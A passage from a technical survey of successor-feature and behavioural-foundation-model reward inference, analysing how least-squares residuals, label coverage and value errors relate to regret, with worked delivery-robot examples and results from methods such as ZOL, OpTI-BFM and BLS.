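1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a state occurs once in 10,000 samples on average, as the quiet room does, 1,000 labels have a 9.5% chance of including it. The 10,000 labels common in benchmark experiments have a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3 divided by the state's frequency, or 30,000 labels here.

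When visits last several steps, labeling whole episodes is less efficient than scattering the labels across the log. If the robot stayed in the room for ten transitions per visit, the same frequency would mean one visit per 100,000 transitions, and the user would have to label about 300,000 consecutive transitions for the same 95% chance of including a visit.

The effect of missing a state depends on the model. Touati and Ollivier point out that if a forward-backward model is perfectly trained and the user averages reward times B over a few samples, the policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere except at those samples, so a penalty at an unlabeled state is treated as zero. Shorter vectors soften this effect because the projection onto B smooths the reward, but they cannot restore a penalty missing from the labels.

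The user can often search the log by position or time of day instead of relying on a random sample to include the relevant transitions. Searching takes little effort, even if labelling takes a lot, and one query for "inside the quiet room" would find the single relevant transition.

### Reweighting the labels by occupancy

Some systems change the labelling distribution after sampling. For the humanoid, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* follows a recipe that weights each labelled state by exp(10r) before averaging reward times B. A state with reward 1 gets about 148 times the weight of a state with reward 0.5, which helps when high rewards are rare. But the recipe has no inverse matrix to compensate for the new weights, so it amounts to ordinary inference for a different reward, r·exp(10r). Under that reward, a penalty of −1 shrinks to about −0.00005, which makes the recipe unsuitable for requests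 that contain penalties.

The paper's own method, ZOL, chooses the weights by where the policy is likely to go. It takes them from the pretrained networks. Because FᵀB already compares a policy's discounted time at each state-action pair with the data, averaging F over starting points gives an estimate of the occupancy ratio:

d(s, a)/ρ(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ)W_zᵀB(s, a), where W_z = E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]

The search for a better task vector then goes as follows:

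1. Start from the usual z.
2. Compute W_z from a stored set of starting states, 256 in most experiments.
3. Compute the ratio for each labelled sample, make it positive with a smooth function, rescale the ratios to average 1, and cap them at 50 or 100.
4. Estimate the policy's return as the weighted average of the rewards, after subtracting their mean.
5. Subtract a penalty for moving far from the initial z and, for some tasks, another for ratios far from 1.
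6. Change z slightly in the direction that raises the total, and go back to step 2, for 100 or 200 rounds.

The penalty on the ratios is the average of (d/ρ − 1)², which equals E_ρ[(d/ρ)²] − 1. It therefore limits the factor in the inequality above and keeps the search near policies for which the labels are informative.

In a toy example of the problem the method addresses, points move around a flat ring, and the data are dense near the inner edge and sparse near the outer one. The requested rewards form a square, two circles and a cross. Ordinary inference produced smooth blurs that mostly matched the dense region, while ZOL recovered recognisable shapes. The paper attributes the blurs to the inference step and describes the features as expressive enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the shapes had been exactly in the span, least squares would have recovered them from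 any sufficiently varied sample, however uneven its density. Either the shapes were partly outside the span, or the shortcut formula without the inverse matrix caused some of the blurring.

On 16 control tasks with four simulated bodies, ZOL raised the average return from 592.5 to 627.2, or 5.9%. (The paper's figure of 10.03% is the mean of the gains on individual tasks, which gives more weight to tasks with low returns.) The largest gain was on the cheetah running task, from 125 to 190. These results used settings chosen separately for each task. In a sweep that applied the same settings to all 16, the averages ranged only from 593.7 to 596.5, so tuning may account for much of the improvement. On eight navigation and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.47, though success fell on three of the five ant-maze tasks.

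ZOL doesn't formally require the reward to be in the span, but it hardly responds to the part outside. Before the adjustments in step 3, the weights are a weighted sum of the entries of B. Least squares makes the residual average to zero against every entry of B, so on the same data the residual drops out of the estimated return:

E_ρ[W_zᵀB · r] = E_ρ[W_zᵀB · (fitted reward + e)] = E_ρ[W_zᵀB · fitted reward]

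Actual rollouts are a much safer way to estimate the RMSE along the selected policy than averaging e² with the estimated ratios as weights, because features that miss a distinction in the reward tend to miss it in the occupancy as well. If B held the delivery robot's two features, the best available estimate of the ratio would be 0.88 for both the quiet room and a corridor, because B is identical in the two places. The true ratio for the quiet room is 1,667. The estimated RMSE on the six-step route would therefore be 0.19, while the true value is 8.16.

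### Choosing labels while acting

An agent can also collect new labels in places that matter for the request. OpTI-BFM, the method of Rupf and colleagues, starts with no labels and repeats these steps:

1. Update the ridge estimate ŵ of the task vector, and the ellipsoid around it, with the rewards observed so far.
2. Draw 128 candidate vectors z from this region.
3. Score each candidate by its forecast return plus a bonus for uncertainty:
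   ψ(s, z)ᵀŵ + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z)), where V = λI + Σφφᵀ
4. Take one action from the best candidate's policy, observe the reward, and return to step 1.

The bonus is large for policies that would visit feature combinations with few labels so far. The method is optimistic, meaning that it runs whichever policy could still be best. The labelling distribution therefore starts broad and narrows towards the states that one policy visits, which partly resolves the circularity.

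Rupf and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped, with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 labelled steps, OpTI-BFM matched the performance of a policy whose task vector came from 50,000 labelled samples of the pretraining data.

OpTI-BFM's regret guarantee assumes that the reward lies in the span of the features. If it does, and the successor features are exact, the total regret over n episodes grows roughly like d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the reward misses the span by up to ζ at each state, the bound gains a term of order ζdn, and the average loss may never vanish. Rupf and colleagues tested this effect by training a small network to reproduce the residual of a cheetah reward, then adding larger and larger multiples of it to the fitted reward. The results were noisy, but on some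 tasks OpTI-BFM lost slightly more than the policy fitted to pretraining data. The researchers suggest that this is because OpTI-BFM relies on linearity both to choose its data and to interpret them.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use almost the same score but search over all task vectors instead of only those in the ellipsoid. They tested it on a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. In one version, each feature marked a 3 × 3 block of cells, and in the other, the features were smooth waves across the grid. Over ten random tasks with noisy rewards, the agent could follow the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 observations. Labelling every cell once would have taken 81 observations, so the experiment is a proof of concept and doesn't show that the method reduces labelling.

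Every reward in that experiment was in the span by construction, and Bagot and colleagues say that the method cannot proceed if the features do not encode the reward. In their exploration plots, the agent with block features entered the blocks efficiently but left some cells unvisited, since any cell in a block is equally useful for learning the weights. If a single corner cell carried a penalty, which the block features cannot encode, the agent might never step on it, and the residual on its own labels would then be zero.

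Requesting fewer labels makes this worse. In another variant, Rupf and colleagues let the agent request a label only when the current features would shrink the ellipsoid by more than a set amount. On the easier tasks, it performed as well with less than a tenth of the labels. Suppose, though, that the delivery robot has labelled 1,000 ordinary steps. By this measure, another ordinary step scores about 0.001, and so does the first step into the quiet room, because its features are the same. The agent would skip the one label that could reveal the missing feature. A user who chooses labels this way should reserve some for states that differ in position, camera image or some other description that doesn't depend on φ.

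## What the residual says about lost performance

A residual matters only if it lowers the agent's return. Regret measures this loss as the difference, under the requested reward, between the return of the best possible policy and the return of the library's policy.

Suppose the third step of the delivery robot's six-step route enters the quiet room, and the ten-step detour is the best policy. With γ = 0.99, the short route returns −15.94 under the requested reward and the detour returns −0.43. The library picks the short route, so the regret is 15.5. Users can't normally calculate the regret this way, because they don't know the best policy. But they do have the residual, and they can relate it to the regret through a general upper limit that is usually far too high, or through an exact identity that contains an unknown.

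### A guarantee for rewards outside the span

The guarantee in the 2016 paper by Barreto and colleagues covers only rewards inside the span. In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues extended it to any reward. Let r be the requested reward, r̂ the fitted reward, and rⱼ the reward for which stored policy j is optimal. Let ε be the largest error in any stored policy's learned action value under the fitted reward. If π is the policy that GPI produces, then

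‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

Here Q* and Q^π are the action values of the best policy and the GPI policy, respectively, under the requested reward, and ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions.

The reward misfit, ‖r − r̂‖, is the largest absolute residual. It is the only part of the limit on lost performance that depends on whether the requested reward lies in the span of the features.

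The distance to the nearest solved task, minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖, depends on which tasks have policies in the library, and is zero if the library has a policy for every task vector. When the corridor robot's library holds only the can policy and the user asks for the bottle, the residual is zero, but the fitted reward differs from the can reward by as much as 1. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 20. The robot actually loses 0.81, the value of fetching the bottle from the start.

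The value error, ε, comes from imperfect training. GPI picks the action with the highest estimated value across all policies in the library, so a single overestimate can lead it to pick a bad action.

Barreto and colleagues conclude that performance should degrade gracefully as the request moves away from the span.

### Where the factor 2/(1 − γ) comes from

The proof relies on a simple fact. If two rewards never differ by more than δ, swapping one for the other changes the return of a fixed policy by at most

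δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

The same limit applies to the best achievable return, since a policy that is best under one reward can lose at most this much under the other. The proof then moves from the requested reward to the fitted reward and back:

Q* − Q^π = (Q* − Q*_r̂) + (Q*_r̂ − Q^π_r̂) + (Q^π_r̂ − Q^π)

The subscript r̂ marks values under the fitted reward.

1. Replacing r with r̂ changes the best achievable value by at most ‖r − r̂‖/(1 − γ).
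2. Under the fitted reward, the GPI policy does at least as well as every stored policy, less 2ε/(1 − γ). Stored policy j is optimal for rⱼ, so under r̂ it falls short of the optimum by at most 2‖r̂ − rⱼ‖/(1 − γ).
3. Returning from r̂ to r changes the value of the GPI policy by at most another ‖r − r̂‖/(1 − γ).

Adding these up gives the guarantee. The misfit counts twice because the fitted reward can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the selected one.

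### The largest residual and the average residual

The delivery robot's largest residual is 20, so with γ = 0.99 the misfit alone adds 2/0.01 × 20 = 4,000 to the regret bound, while the true regret is 15.5. This bound is uninformative because the requested rewards all lie between −21 and 9, so the values of any two policies can differ by at most 30/0.01 = 3,000.

The limit is so high because it allows for a residual of 20 at every step forever, while the robot enters the quiet room only once. Some tasks do reach this limit. Suppose a robot must choose between two endless corridors, and the requested reward is 20 per step in one and -20 per step in the other. If the library's only feature is a constant and half the labels come from each corridor, the fitted reward is 0 everywhere. The robot may then choose the wrong corridor and incur a regret of exactly 4,000, so no general limit based only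 on the largest residual can be lower.

A more basic problem is that the regression doesn't minimise the largest residual, and may not even reveal it. The guarantee needs the maximum over all state-action pairs, including those nobody has labelled. Least squares minimises an average of squares on the labelling distribution ρ. For a labelled transition x, the two are linked by

|e(x)| ≤ RMSE/√ρ(x)

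because x alone contributes ρ(x)e(x)² to the mean squared residual. The robot's RMSE of 0.200 therefore allows a residual of up to 0.200/√0.0001 = 20 at a transition that occurs once in 10,000 labels, and the quiet room reaches this limit. For a transition with no labels, the RMSE gives no limit.

One could instead choose the task vector that minimises the largest residual. Barreto and colleagues leave the fitting criterion open, and this one requires only a linear programme. For the robot, this fit sets the reward for every step other than a delivery to −11, halfway between −1 and −21. The largest residual falls to 10 and the guarantee to 2,000, but the robot still takes the shortest route, so its regret is still 15.5. A single wrong label could also distort the fit.

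For finite environments, Di Ventura and colleagues derive a limit that does match least squares. When one reward replaces another, a fixed policy's value changes by at most

√(Σe²)/(1 − γ)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Least squares minimises this quantity if the labels are a uniform sample of those pairs. Unfortunately, the square root of a sum of squares is never smaller than its largest entry, so for any given fit this limit is never tighter than the one based on the maximum. It also grows with the environment. With N pairs, √(Σe²) is √N times the uniform RMSE, which is a factor of about 20 for a grid with 104 cells and four actions. In a continuous environment the factor is infinite.

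### An exact expression for the regret

To do better, the user has to take account of where policies go. (Tu and colleagues' bound does this too, using the successor measure, which records a policy's discounted visits to each state.) An exact expression needs only the fact that returns add up. Write J_r(π) for the return of policy π from the start under reward r. The requested reward is the fitted reward plus the residual, so for any fixed policy

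J_r(π) = J_r̂(π) + J_e(π)

This doesn't work for optimal values, because the best policy can change with the reward. Touati and Ollivier give the example of an agent that has to reach the nearer of two equally rewarding goals. Its optimal action value is not a weighted sum of the optimal values for each goal alone.

Let π* be the best policy for the request and π̂ the policy the library selects. Applying the equation to both and subtracting gives

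regret = J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂)
= [J_e(π*) − J_e(π̂)] − [J_r̂(π̂) − J_r̂(π*)]

The regret is the residual return of the best policy minus that of the selected policy, less the margin by which the selected policy wins under the fitted reward. There is no inequality and no factor of 1/(1 − γ). For the delivery robot, the numbers (rounded) are these:

| | Requested reward | Fitted reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
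| Return of the detour (π*) | −0.43 | −0.44 | 0.02 |
| Return of the short route (π̂) | −15.94 | 3.65 | −19.59 |
| Detour minus short route | 15.52 | −4.09 | 19.61 |

The residual does not show a difference of 19.61 between the two routes. But the short route saves four steps, and the fitted reward accounts for this correctly, so the regret is 4.09 lower.

If the selected policy is optimal for the fitted reward, the margin can't be negative, and the regret is at most J_e(π*) − J_e(π̂). So only the part of the residual that differs between the two policies can cause regret. Suppose the room with the penalty of 20 were a storeroom that neither route passes, and the log again contained one visit to it. The RMSE, the R², the largest residual and the guarantee of 4,000 would not change, but the regret would be zero. The regret would also be zero if every possible route went through the quiet room,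 because the robot would incur the penalty on any of them.

The identity also leads to a tighter limit for users who know roughly how much the two policies overlap. Let D be the share of discounted time by which their occupancies differ, which is half the sum of |d* − d̂| over all transitions. If the selected policy is optimal for the fitted reward, then

regret ≤ D · (max e − min e)/(1 − γ)

For the two endless corridors, D is 1 and the limit is again 4,000. For the delivery robot, D is only 0.047 if one groups transitions by type and treats the time after a delivery as a state with no reward, because most of the discounted time falls after the delivery on either route. This lowers the limit to about 95, which is still six times the true regret but much more useful than 4,000.

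The user can't measure J_e(π*) because π* is unknown. Labelled rollouts of the selected policy give J_e(π̂), which is enough to reveal the problem for the delivery robot, because the rollouts show a residual return of −19.59. They don't reveal the problem with the corridor robot's charging-point request. If the charging point is three steps away and γ = 0.9, the regret is 8.1, and all of it comes from J_e(π*).

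Poor coverage or value errors can lead to selecting a policy that isn't optimal for the fitted reward. The margin can then be negative, which adds to the regret. In the bottle request with only the can policy in the library, both residual returns are zero and the margin is −0.81, so the regret is 0.81.

Value errors that leave the ranking of actions unchanged do not reduce performance. In the grid-world experiments in *Robust Successor Features*, for example, an agent trained with a single step penalty had the worst mean value error of the four agents, 0.263, but chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, the second-best result. Another agent, trained with a single slipping probability, had a lower value error of 0.186 but chose the optimal action in only 86.8% of states.

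### Three kinds of error, and what finer features do to them

Di Ventura and colleagues turned the structure of this guarantee into a general scheme for comparing methods that handle new rewards without further training. They divide the limit on the loss into three parts:

- Reward error arises when the method's representation of the reward differs from the reward itself. For successor features, this is the residual.
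- Inference error arises when the method can't fully carry out the step from the reward to the best policy, for example because GPI searches only a finite set of policies.
- Approximation error arises when the learned forecasts are inaccurate.

For a finite library, these correspond to the reward misfit, the distance to the nearest solved task, and the value error.

They tested the scheme in Four Rooms, a grid world with 104 states, four actions and no randomness, with γ = 0.95. It is small enough to compute optimal policies and exact successor features directly, so every error comes from the representation. Each requested reward was a bell-shaped bump around a goal. The features marked square blocks of cells, and the experiment varied the size of the blocks. Blocks of 4 × 4 cells gave 9 features, blocks of 2 × 2 gave 36, and single cells gave 104. As the features became finer, the errors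 changed as follows:

| Method | Reward error | Inference error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI over a fixed number of policies | Falls to zero | Rises | Smallest of the three methods |
| A policy for every task vector | Falls to zero | None by construction | Larger, and rises |
| Forward-backward representation | None by definition | Largest part of the total, but falls | Larger, and rises |

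With one feature per cell, every reward that depends only on the state is in the span, so its residual is zero. But the task vector then has 104 weights, so a fixed set of policies leaves larger gaps between solved tasks, and generalising over all task vectors is harder for a network. Di Ventura and colleagues found that total error was comparable across the methods. Adding features until the residual disappears may therefore only move the error to where the residual test can't detect it.

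For methods that generalise across task vectors, a request far from the training tasks also raises the approximation error, even if the request is in the span. With GPI, the same distance counts as inference error.

The forward-backward row has no reward error mostly because of how the scheme classifies errors. It counts the limits of the model's finite vectors as inference error, because they stem from an imperfect factorisation of where policies go. Di Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that reward error and inference error are closely related, and the residual on B is still worth computing.

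Approximation error was measured by comparing values instead of successor features. A grid can have many shortest paths to the same goal, and policies that follow different ones have different successor features but the same values. Comparing the features directly would have counted these harmless differences as errors.

### A missing factor in the approximation term

The full bound in the appendix by Di Ventura and colleagues multiplies the reward error and the inference error by 2/(1 − γ), as the earlier theorems do. But it omits this factor from the approximation term, which is the length of the task vector times the largest error in the learned successor features. With γ = 0.95, that makes the term 40 times too small.

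The slip seems to come from Borsa and colleagues, who also put the value error outside the factor and cite the 2016 paper for the proof. In the theorem they cite, Barreto and colleagues put the value error inside the brackets, so the factor multiplies it.

A small example shows that the factor is necessary. A robot has one state and two actions, waiting and spinning. The single feature is 0 for waiting and 1 for spinning, and w = −1, so the rewards are 0 and −1. The best policy always waits. Its successor feature is 0 for waiting and 1 for spinning once and then waiting. Suppose the learned value of both is 0.5 and the robot breaks the tie by spinning. It then spins at every step and loses 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The reward error and inference error are both zero, and the largest error in the successor feature is 0.5, so the appendix would limit the loss to 0.5. With the factor restored, the limit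 is 40 × 0.5 = 20, which equals the actual loss.

The simplified theorem in the main text has unnamed constants, so it holds if they may depend on γ. The Four Rooms results for approximation error also stand as measurements, since they are plain value differences, but a reader must multiply them by 40 to get a limit on lost return. An error of 0.1 in the learned values contributes as much to the guarantee as a largest residual of 0.1, so without that factor the value error could look negligible beside the reward misfit in the residual test.

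### Changed dynamics

All of these limits assume that the environment is the one in which the library's policies trained. *Robust Successor Features* drops this assumption. Its agent learns from environments with different transition probabilities, and the user gives it the probabilities of the new environment along with the task vector. Let wⱼ be the task vector of stored policy j, φ_max the largest length of the feature vector, and η the largest error in the learned forecasts. The regret is then at most

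2/(1 − γ) · [φ_max · minⱼ(‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ)² · maxⱼ κⱼ + ‖w‖η]

κⱼ is an upper limit on the sum, over all next states, of the absolute differences between their probabilities in the new environment and in the one for policy j. It is at most 2. Suppose a robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If a wet floor changes these figures to 65% and 17.5%, the sum is 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.3.

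κⱼ appears under a minimum and again under a maximum. The minimum requires only one stored task that resembles the request in both reward and dynamics. The maximum requires every stored task to have similar dynamics, because any policy in the library can determine the GPI action. A policy from a dry floor may have an overoptimistic forecast on a wet one, and its score can beat that of a policy suited to the wet floor. If all the dynamics match, both terms vanish and the limit reduces to the one in the 2016 paper by Barreto and colleagues, with the value error inside the brackets.

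This limit is even less useful numerically than the earlier one. With γ = 0.99, the term containing the maximum exceeds the largest possible loss for any policy unless every κⱼ is below about 0.0001. The limit also applies to an agent that uses the correct probabilities for at least the first step of each forecast, which an ordinary successor-feature library doesn't do.

The limit has no residual term, because the theorem assumes that the requested reward is in the span. A library can therefore lose a lot of return with a residual of zero. Suppose the delivery robot's user asks only for quick deliveries, with −1 per transition and +10 for a delivery. This request is exactly in the span, and the library forecasts a return of 3.66 for the six-step route. Then someone locks a door on that route. The robot keeps trying the door forever, for a return of −100, although the detour would still return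 −0.43. Labelling these new transitions doesn't reveal the failure, because the requested and fitted rewards are both −1 for each one, which leaves the residual at zero. The user can detect the failure only by comparing the forecast return with the return the robot actually collects.

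## How a small residual hides an error that changes behaviour

The delivery robot's fit has an R² of 0.992, and the robot still drives into the quiet room. The fitted reward is −1.002 for every step except the delivery, which earns 9. Without discounting, the two routes are therefore worth

short route: 5 × (−1.002) + 9 = 3.99
detour: 9 × (−1.002) + 9 = −0.02

so the robot takes the short route. Under the requested reward that route returns −16 and the detour returns 0, which means the robot loses 16. The regret identity gives the same figure. The residual returns of the two routes differ by 20.01, the short route wins by 4.01 under the fitted reward, and 20.01 − 4.01 = 16.

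No other task vector would have produced the right behaviour. The fitted returns of the two routes differ by 4w₂, so the short route has the higher return whenever w₂ is negative. If w₂ is positive, every extra step adds reward and the robot never finishes. In other cases, the span contains a reward that would produce the right behaviour, but least squares does not select it.

### Rare decisive states

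The quiet room appears once in 10,000 transitions, so it hardly affects the average. The fit can miss a rarely reached goal for the same reason. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labelled transitions are in one room, and 10 of those reach a goal with a reward of 1. The library has a feature for being in the room but none for the goal. Least squares assigns a reward of 0.1 to every step in the room, so the robot goes there and then has no reason to move on to the goal.

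The RMSE is 0.03, which looks tiny next to a reward of 1. This time the poor fit shows up in R², which is only 0.10.

*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) reports this pattern in simulated mazes, where fewer than 1% of transitions carry a reward. With features from TD-JEPA, a method that learns features by predicting their future values, the fitted reward was high across nearly the whole room that contained the goal. With an added training penalty that pushes each state's feature vector to concentrate on a few large entries, the fitted reward peaked at the goal, and average success on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks, rose from 38.0% to 48.4%.

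More labels did not close the gap. In six of nine domains, the reward fitted from the sparse features tracked the distance to the goal (or the true reward, where there was no goal) significantly better at almost every sample size from 10,000 labels to the full dataset. This suggests that the features, rather than a shortage of labels, made the reward flat.

The evidence that sharper rewards caused the better policies is weaker, because the penalty also changed the features and therefore the policies trained on them. In one large maze, success rose from 57.2% to 70.6% although the fitted reward did not track the distance significantly better. In a puzzle domain, success rose from 15.6% to 22.0% although neither fitted reward tracked the distance at all.

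### Near-ties

When two actions have almost the same value, a small error can reverse the choice between them. Kolomeytsev (2026) analyses these errors in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* using the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If no action's estimated value is off by more than Λ, the choice can change only where the gap is at most 2Λ, because the best action can be underestimated by up to Λ and another overestimated by up to Λ.

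By the same argument, the loss is limited. Suppose a robot can leave through a door worth 5.00 or one worth 5.01, and the fitted reward overvalues the first by 0.02. The robot picks the wrong door and loses 0.01. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a small gap makes the wrong choice more likely but also reduces the resulting loss. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the harmful cases are those where the gap is about as large as the error and neither is small.

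A tie is more dangerous when it exists only in the fitted reward. Suppose the office building has a second six-step route, which avoids the quiet room. The fitted reward gives both six-step routes a return of 3.99, but under the requested reward the new route returns 4 and the one through the quiet room returns −16. Whether the robot loses 20 then depends on the order in which the software lists the actions, or on an error of 0.001 in the learned successor features. The limit of 2Λ does not rule out this loss, because the fitted return of one route is wrong by about 20.

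### Small errors that repeat

A reward error too small to notice on one transition can dominate the return if the agent can collect it at every step. Suppose the user gives the delivery robot a reward of 10 for a delivery and 2 for picking up the parcel, with no time penalty. Each of the 500 logged episodes contains one pickup. The library has no pickup feature, so least squares spreads the total pickup reward of 1,000 evenly over the 9,500 non-delivery transitions, giving each 0.105.

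With γ = 0.99, a robot that has its parcel and stands next to the delivery point can deliver now for 10. It can also drive around for one step and deliver afterwards, which is worth

0.105 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.005

The comparison is the same at the next step, so the robot never delivers. The fit's R² of 0.96 doesn't reveal this problem. The list of largest residuals doesn't identify the cause either, because it contains 500 pickups with a residual of 1.9, while the harm comes from the residual of −0.105 on each of the other steps.

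In general, stalling yields a higher return than finishing once the fitted reward for an ordinary step exceeds 1 − γ times the reward for finishing, which is 1% here. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from imitation learning, where a classifier rewards an agent for behaving like an expert. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead return from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move. At γ = 0.99, looping yields a higher return than finishing if the first move earns more than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. The common reward examined in the paper is never negative, and in this example the first move earns 63% as much as the move to the goal.

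*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how agents that receive only negative rewards tend to end the episode as soon as they can, whether or not they have completed the task.

### Optimisation moves towards overestimated rewards

On the labelled data, the least-squares residual is uncorrelated with the fitted reward, so transitions with a high fitted reward have no general tendency to be overestimated. But a policy that maximises the fitted reward may visit states outside the labelled data, where this need not hold.

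Suppose a robot's requested reward at speed v is v − 0.2v², because speed is useful up to a point and then makes the ride too rough. The features are v and a constant, and the labels evenly cover speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second. The curve is almost straight over that range, so the fit, 0.8v + 0.033, has an RMSE of 0.015 and an R² of 0.996. But the robot can reach 5 metres per second, and maximising the fitted reward selects that speed, where the fitted reward is 4.03 and the requested reward is 0. The best speed is 2.5 metres per second, which earns a requested reward of 1.25, and even the fastest labelled speed earns 0.8.

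Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied the same effect in larger simulations. In one, a few autonomous cars regulate highway traffic, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. The cars were trained to maximise average speed instead, which correlates well with the true reward under ordinary human driving. They blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 under the human-like policy and −930 for cars trained on the true reward.

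They also proved how far a correlation can be trusted once the policy changes. Let c be the correlation between the fitted and requested rewards on the labelled data, and σ_r̂ and σ_r their standard deviations there. If a policy changes the average fitted reward per step by Δ_r̂, the average requested reward changes by at least

(σ_r/c) · [Δ_r̂/σ_r̂ − √((1 − c²)χ²)]

Here χ² is the average of (d/ρ)² minus 1, so it measures how far the policy's occupancy d has moved from the labelling distribution ρ. For a least-squares fit with a constant feature, c² is R². The delivery robot has R² = 0.992, and its six-step route has χ² = 277.8 when every step counts equally. By the theorem, the average requested reward per step can then be at most 2.171 lower on the route than in the log. It is actually 2.165 lower, falling from −0.502 to −2.667, so this bound, like the earlier one for this route, is nearly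 exact. An R² of 0.992 is weak evidence about a route that visits this room 1,667 times as often as the log does.

The change in behaviour can also be abrupt. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. In a finite environment, the occupancies of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that never randomises. The optimal policy for a reward is at the corner furthest in the reward's direction. Tilting the reward slightly often leaves the same corner furthest, so the error does no harm. Past a critical angle, a different corner is furthest, and the optimal policy switches to the one there.

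They tested how often this matters by optimising imperfect rewards harder and harder in grid worlds and other small environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The imperfect rewards were mixtures of the true reward and a random one, so the percentage doesn't carry over to regression fits. A policy library can't stop before the fall, because it returns a policy already trained to maximise the fitted reward.

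Sikchi and colleagues took three pretrained behavioural foundation models and searched among each model's policies with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for 3 million steps. The search improved on the policy that least squares had selected when it used logged data and the fitted reward. But when the agent gathered its own data, optimising the fitted reward could lower performance under the true reward. They conjecture that the agent reached states unlike the pretraining data, where the fitted reward was less accurate. Searches with the true reward consistently did better, whichever data they used.

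### High and low rewards in the wrong order

A least-squares fit can also rank the best state below the worst. Suppose a robot waits for its next job somewhere along a corridor, and the user rewards it at each step according to where it waits. The features are a constant and the position x, which is 0 at the west end, 1 in the middle and 2 at the east end. The library has a good policy for every task vector. The last column of the table shows another reward in the span, 0.037 + 0.01x.

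| Position | Share of labels | Requested reward | Least-squares fit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West end | 9% | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 90.9% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.047 |
| East end | 0.1% | 1 | −0.477 | 0.057 |

The least-squares fit has an RMSE of 0.047 and an R² of 0.90. It matches the rewards at the two common positions almost perfectly, but the straight line through them gives the east end a negative reward, so the robot waits in the west and earns half the reward it could.

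The alternative fits poorly, with an RMSE of 0.149, slightly worse than that of a constant reward. But it ranks the east end first, so the robot goes there and earns the full reward. The residual therefore puts these two task vectors in the wrong order.

### Choosing the task vector by order as well as fit

Tu and colleagues turned this observation into a method, which they call BLS, for "beyond least squares". They motivate it with a limit on the regret of a policy that is optimal for the fitted reward:

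regret ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞

The first factor is the total difference between the discounted visits that the library's policy and the best policy make to each state, measured from the starting state where it is largest. The second factor is the largest absolute residual. The proof starts from the regret identity, drops the margin under the fitted reward, and replaces every residual with the largest one.

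The limit is zero if either factor is zero, but it is numerically loose. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.99, the limit from the usual starting point is about 189, even with transitions grouped by type, while the true regret is 15.5.

The first factor depends on the unknown best policy, so Tu and colleagues use the order of the rewards as a substitute. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the least-squares task vector z_LS.
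2. Divide the labelled states into a high-reward group G and a low-reward group N.
3. Change z by gradient descent to reduce the sum of a soft-margin loss and λ times a trust-region loss.
4. Rescale z to length one after each change, and stop after 500 changes.

The soft-margin loss is

log Σ_G exp(−φᵀz) + log Σ_N exp(φᵀz)

The exponentials give most weight to the worst violations. The first term mainly raises the lowest fitted rewards in the high group, and the second mainly lowers the highest fitted rewards in the low group. The trust-region loss keeps the new fitted reward near the old one:

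E[(φᵀz − φᵀz_LS)²]

This second loss is exactly the amount by which a task vector's mean squared error exceeds the least-squares error, because the product of the least-squares residual and each feature averages to zero. λ therefore sets how heavily a worse fit is penalised.

On OGBench, the high group contained only the states with the maximum reward. The table shows average success rates over nine domains for five ways of learning the features, with the agent observing either its physical state or camera images. FB stands for forward-backward representations, and HILP for Hilbert representations.

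| Features | State, least squares | State, BLS | Images, least squares | Images, BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

The method also helped when most states had some reward. With the top 5% of rewards as the high group, it improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks, averaged over four kinds of features, and on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. The adjustment took less than 1.5 seconds per task.

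Tu and colleagues do not report how well their task vectors fit. Least squares gives the lowest squared error on the labelled data by construction, and rescaling can't change that, so the new task vectors fitted no better than the old least-squares ones, and usually worse. Yet on average they produced better policies. RMSE is therefore a poor way to choose among several candidate task vectors for one request, although the least-squares residual still tests whether the request is in the span.

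The clearest result comes from an experiment on the number of features. Tu and colleagues trained HILP on a medium-sized maze with feature vectors of different lengths d, and kept the number of labels fixed:

| d | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

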